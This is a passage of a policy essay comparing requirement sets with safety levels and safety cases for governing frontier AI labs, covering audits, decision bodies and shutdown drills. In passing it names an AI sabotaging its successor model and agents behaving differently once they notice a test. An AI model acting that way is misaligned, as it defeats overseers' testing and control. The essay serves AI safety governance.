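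The cyber test conflicts with the research set and could later conflict with the public set. Its union with the research set contains Network 2, which removes the internet access that the testers want. They could build an imitation of the internet, but an agent may behave differently if it notices. The union with the public set contains the biology filter, which could stay on because the testers only need to switch off the cyber filter. However, if the public model later needs a cyber filter, the same copy can't have that filter both on and off, so the company would have to give the testers a separate copy with its own requirements.

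If nobody can implement the full union of requirements, someone has to decide what to do, and the specification has to name that person or body. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The newer training guidelines give each senior reviewer a veto, according to 卜, and the reviewers include the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety. The forum post *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* lists Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust for high-risk cases, and several internal councils at Google DeepMind.

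These bodies all belong to the companies. They can reasonably settle a conflict between research speed and the secrecy of the company's own methods, but if the conflict concerns danger to outsiders, a regulator or another independent body should decide before the work starts. The Straits Times reported in September that President Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. Such a board could make these decisions if the government gave it the authority and staff with enough technical knowledge.

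### Objections to sets

The 20 different requirements in the three tables can be combined into 442,368 possible sets. Three of the boundaries have two ranks each, so each boundary can be absent, weaker or stronger, and the other 14 requirements are either present or absent, which gives 3³ × 2¹⁴. Nobody needs to write down all these sets, because a standards body could publish a few named profiles, such as "research", "public biology" and "cyber test", and companies could combine them. A dozen profiles would have 66 pairs, most of which no company would need. NIST is taking a similar approach with its planned overlays for particular uses of AI. Named profiles bring back some rounding up, because a profile written for a typical project will include requirements that an unusual one doesn't need.

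A more serious problem is that sets make companies hard to compare. Suppose two companies each meet nine of the ten research requirements, but one lacks Records and the other lacks Code review. A score of nine out of ten would make them look equal, although the company without Code review might let its AI sabotage the next model. Each company could publish a list of its gaps, which would show the difference, but only readers who understand what code review does would know why it matters. A minister with little time would still prefer a level. RAND made a similar case for levels, and a gap list doesn't fully answer it.

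Companies might also meet only the easy requirements and advertise how many they met. To prevent this, a company should be able to claim a profile only if it meets every requirement or has recorded an exception for each one it doesn't. A company could also describe a research model as an ordinary coding assistant to get a shorter list of requirements. The capability rule makes this harder, because a model that can automate research must meet the research set whatever its developer calls it.

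The three sets share only one requirement, Halt 1. If a mandatory minimum for every company contained only what every use needs, it would therefore require companies only to be able to stop their models within an hour. A regulator could choose a higher minimum on other grounds, for instance by requiring Records and a named risk owner everywhere, and could make some requirements conditional, such as Weights 2 for anyone who holds secret weights. A minimum of this kind is still worth having because a company can't negotiate its way below it, but most of the protection has to come from the profiles.

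Audits would be expensive. Checking that a company has reached Level 3 may also mean examining many safeguards, but sets make it harder to skip any of them, and each environment needs its own evidence. Auditors could reduce the cost by examining five of the 15 combined requirements each year, chosen at random. They would then have a one-in-three chance of examining the requirement with a particular gap in any year, and about a 70% chance over three years. That is too slow for Weights 4 or Halt 2, which should get a full test every year. Nobody has published an estimate of what such audits would cost. Running the safeguards is also expensive, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes such spending as a hidden operational tax.

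Sets would give the public a weaker signal than levels, though perhaps not by much. "Research profile, two open gaps" is nearly as short as "Level 4" and more informative. But publishing a full list of gaps would also help attackers. A company with no working protection against bribery, for example, should not announce it. Regulators and auditors could see the complete list immediately, while the public saw only the number and general type of gaps at first, and the details once the company had fixed them. The public would then have to trust the auditor about the most dangerous gaps, which it has the most reason to care about.

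### Sets and safety arguments

Another option is to require an explanation instead of a list. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic has since moved in this direction. Clymer and colleagues describe how to build such an explanation. The developer describes the whole system and where it will operate, names the outcomes it must prevent, and divides the system into parts. It then argues that no part is likely to cause those outcomes alone, and that the parts won't cause them together. The target could be a probability, such as less than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during the period of use.

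This handles combinations better than a list does, because the developer has to consider how the parts might interact. It also works well for new dangers. If AISI had written out how its July test could harm a stranger, it might have noticed that open internet access gave a capable agent the means to do so. A checklist for protecting AISI's own systems would have shown few problems.

But a written argument can leave out something basic, as OpenAI's summary of its September safety case left out the need to stop the run. A requirement like Halt 2 would have drawn reviewers' attention to that need, and a drill might have revealed the fault in the automatic shutdown.

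Clymer and colleagues want to turn safety arguments into hard standards wherever possible, because such standards are more objective and make it easier to hold developers to account. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case should change throughout a system's life and fit its particular setting, so turning it into fixed rules removes its main advantage. They also warn of "paper safety", in which people produce documents that only confirm what the company already wanted to do. But they don't oppose standards in general, and they count the lack of established rules that developers could derive specific requirements from among the biggest difficulties for AI safety cases.

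In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus and note that AI companies' practices often don't match established risk management. A list or an argument written now will therefore contain mistakes, and those in an argument may be harder for an outsider to find. The list should have a review date and require results that companies can achieve in new ways.

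Researchers also disagree about how to test a safety argument. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts prepare a "risk case" against the system, so that regulators hear both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history is a reason for caution about the format, but a weaker reason to reject organised criticism, since a company that writes its own safety argument has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

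The two approaches work best together. The requirement set would be the minimum for a use, and the developer would also have to argue that the set is enough in the developer's particular case. The argument could add requirements, such as the sixteenth, for customers' text, but it could remove one only through a recorded exception. Permission to continue would end if new evidence showed that the argument or a required result no longer held. Clymer and colleagues recommend revoking certification immediately in such cases, and OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause all affected training runs.
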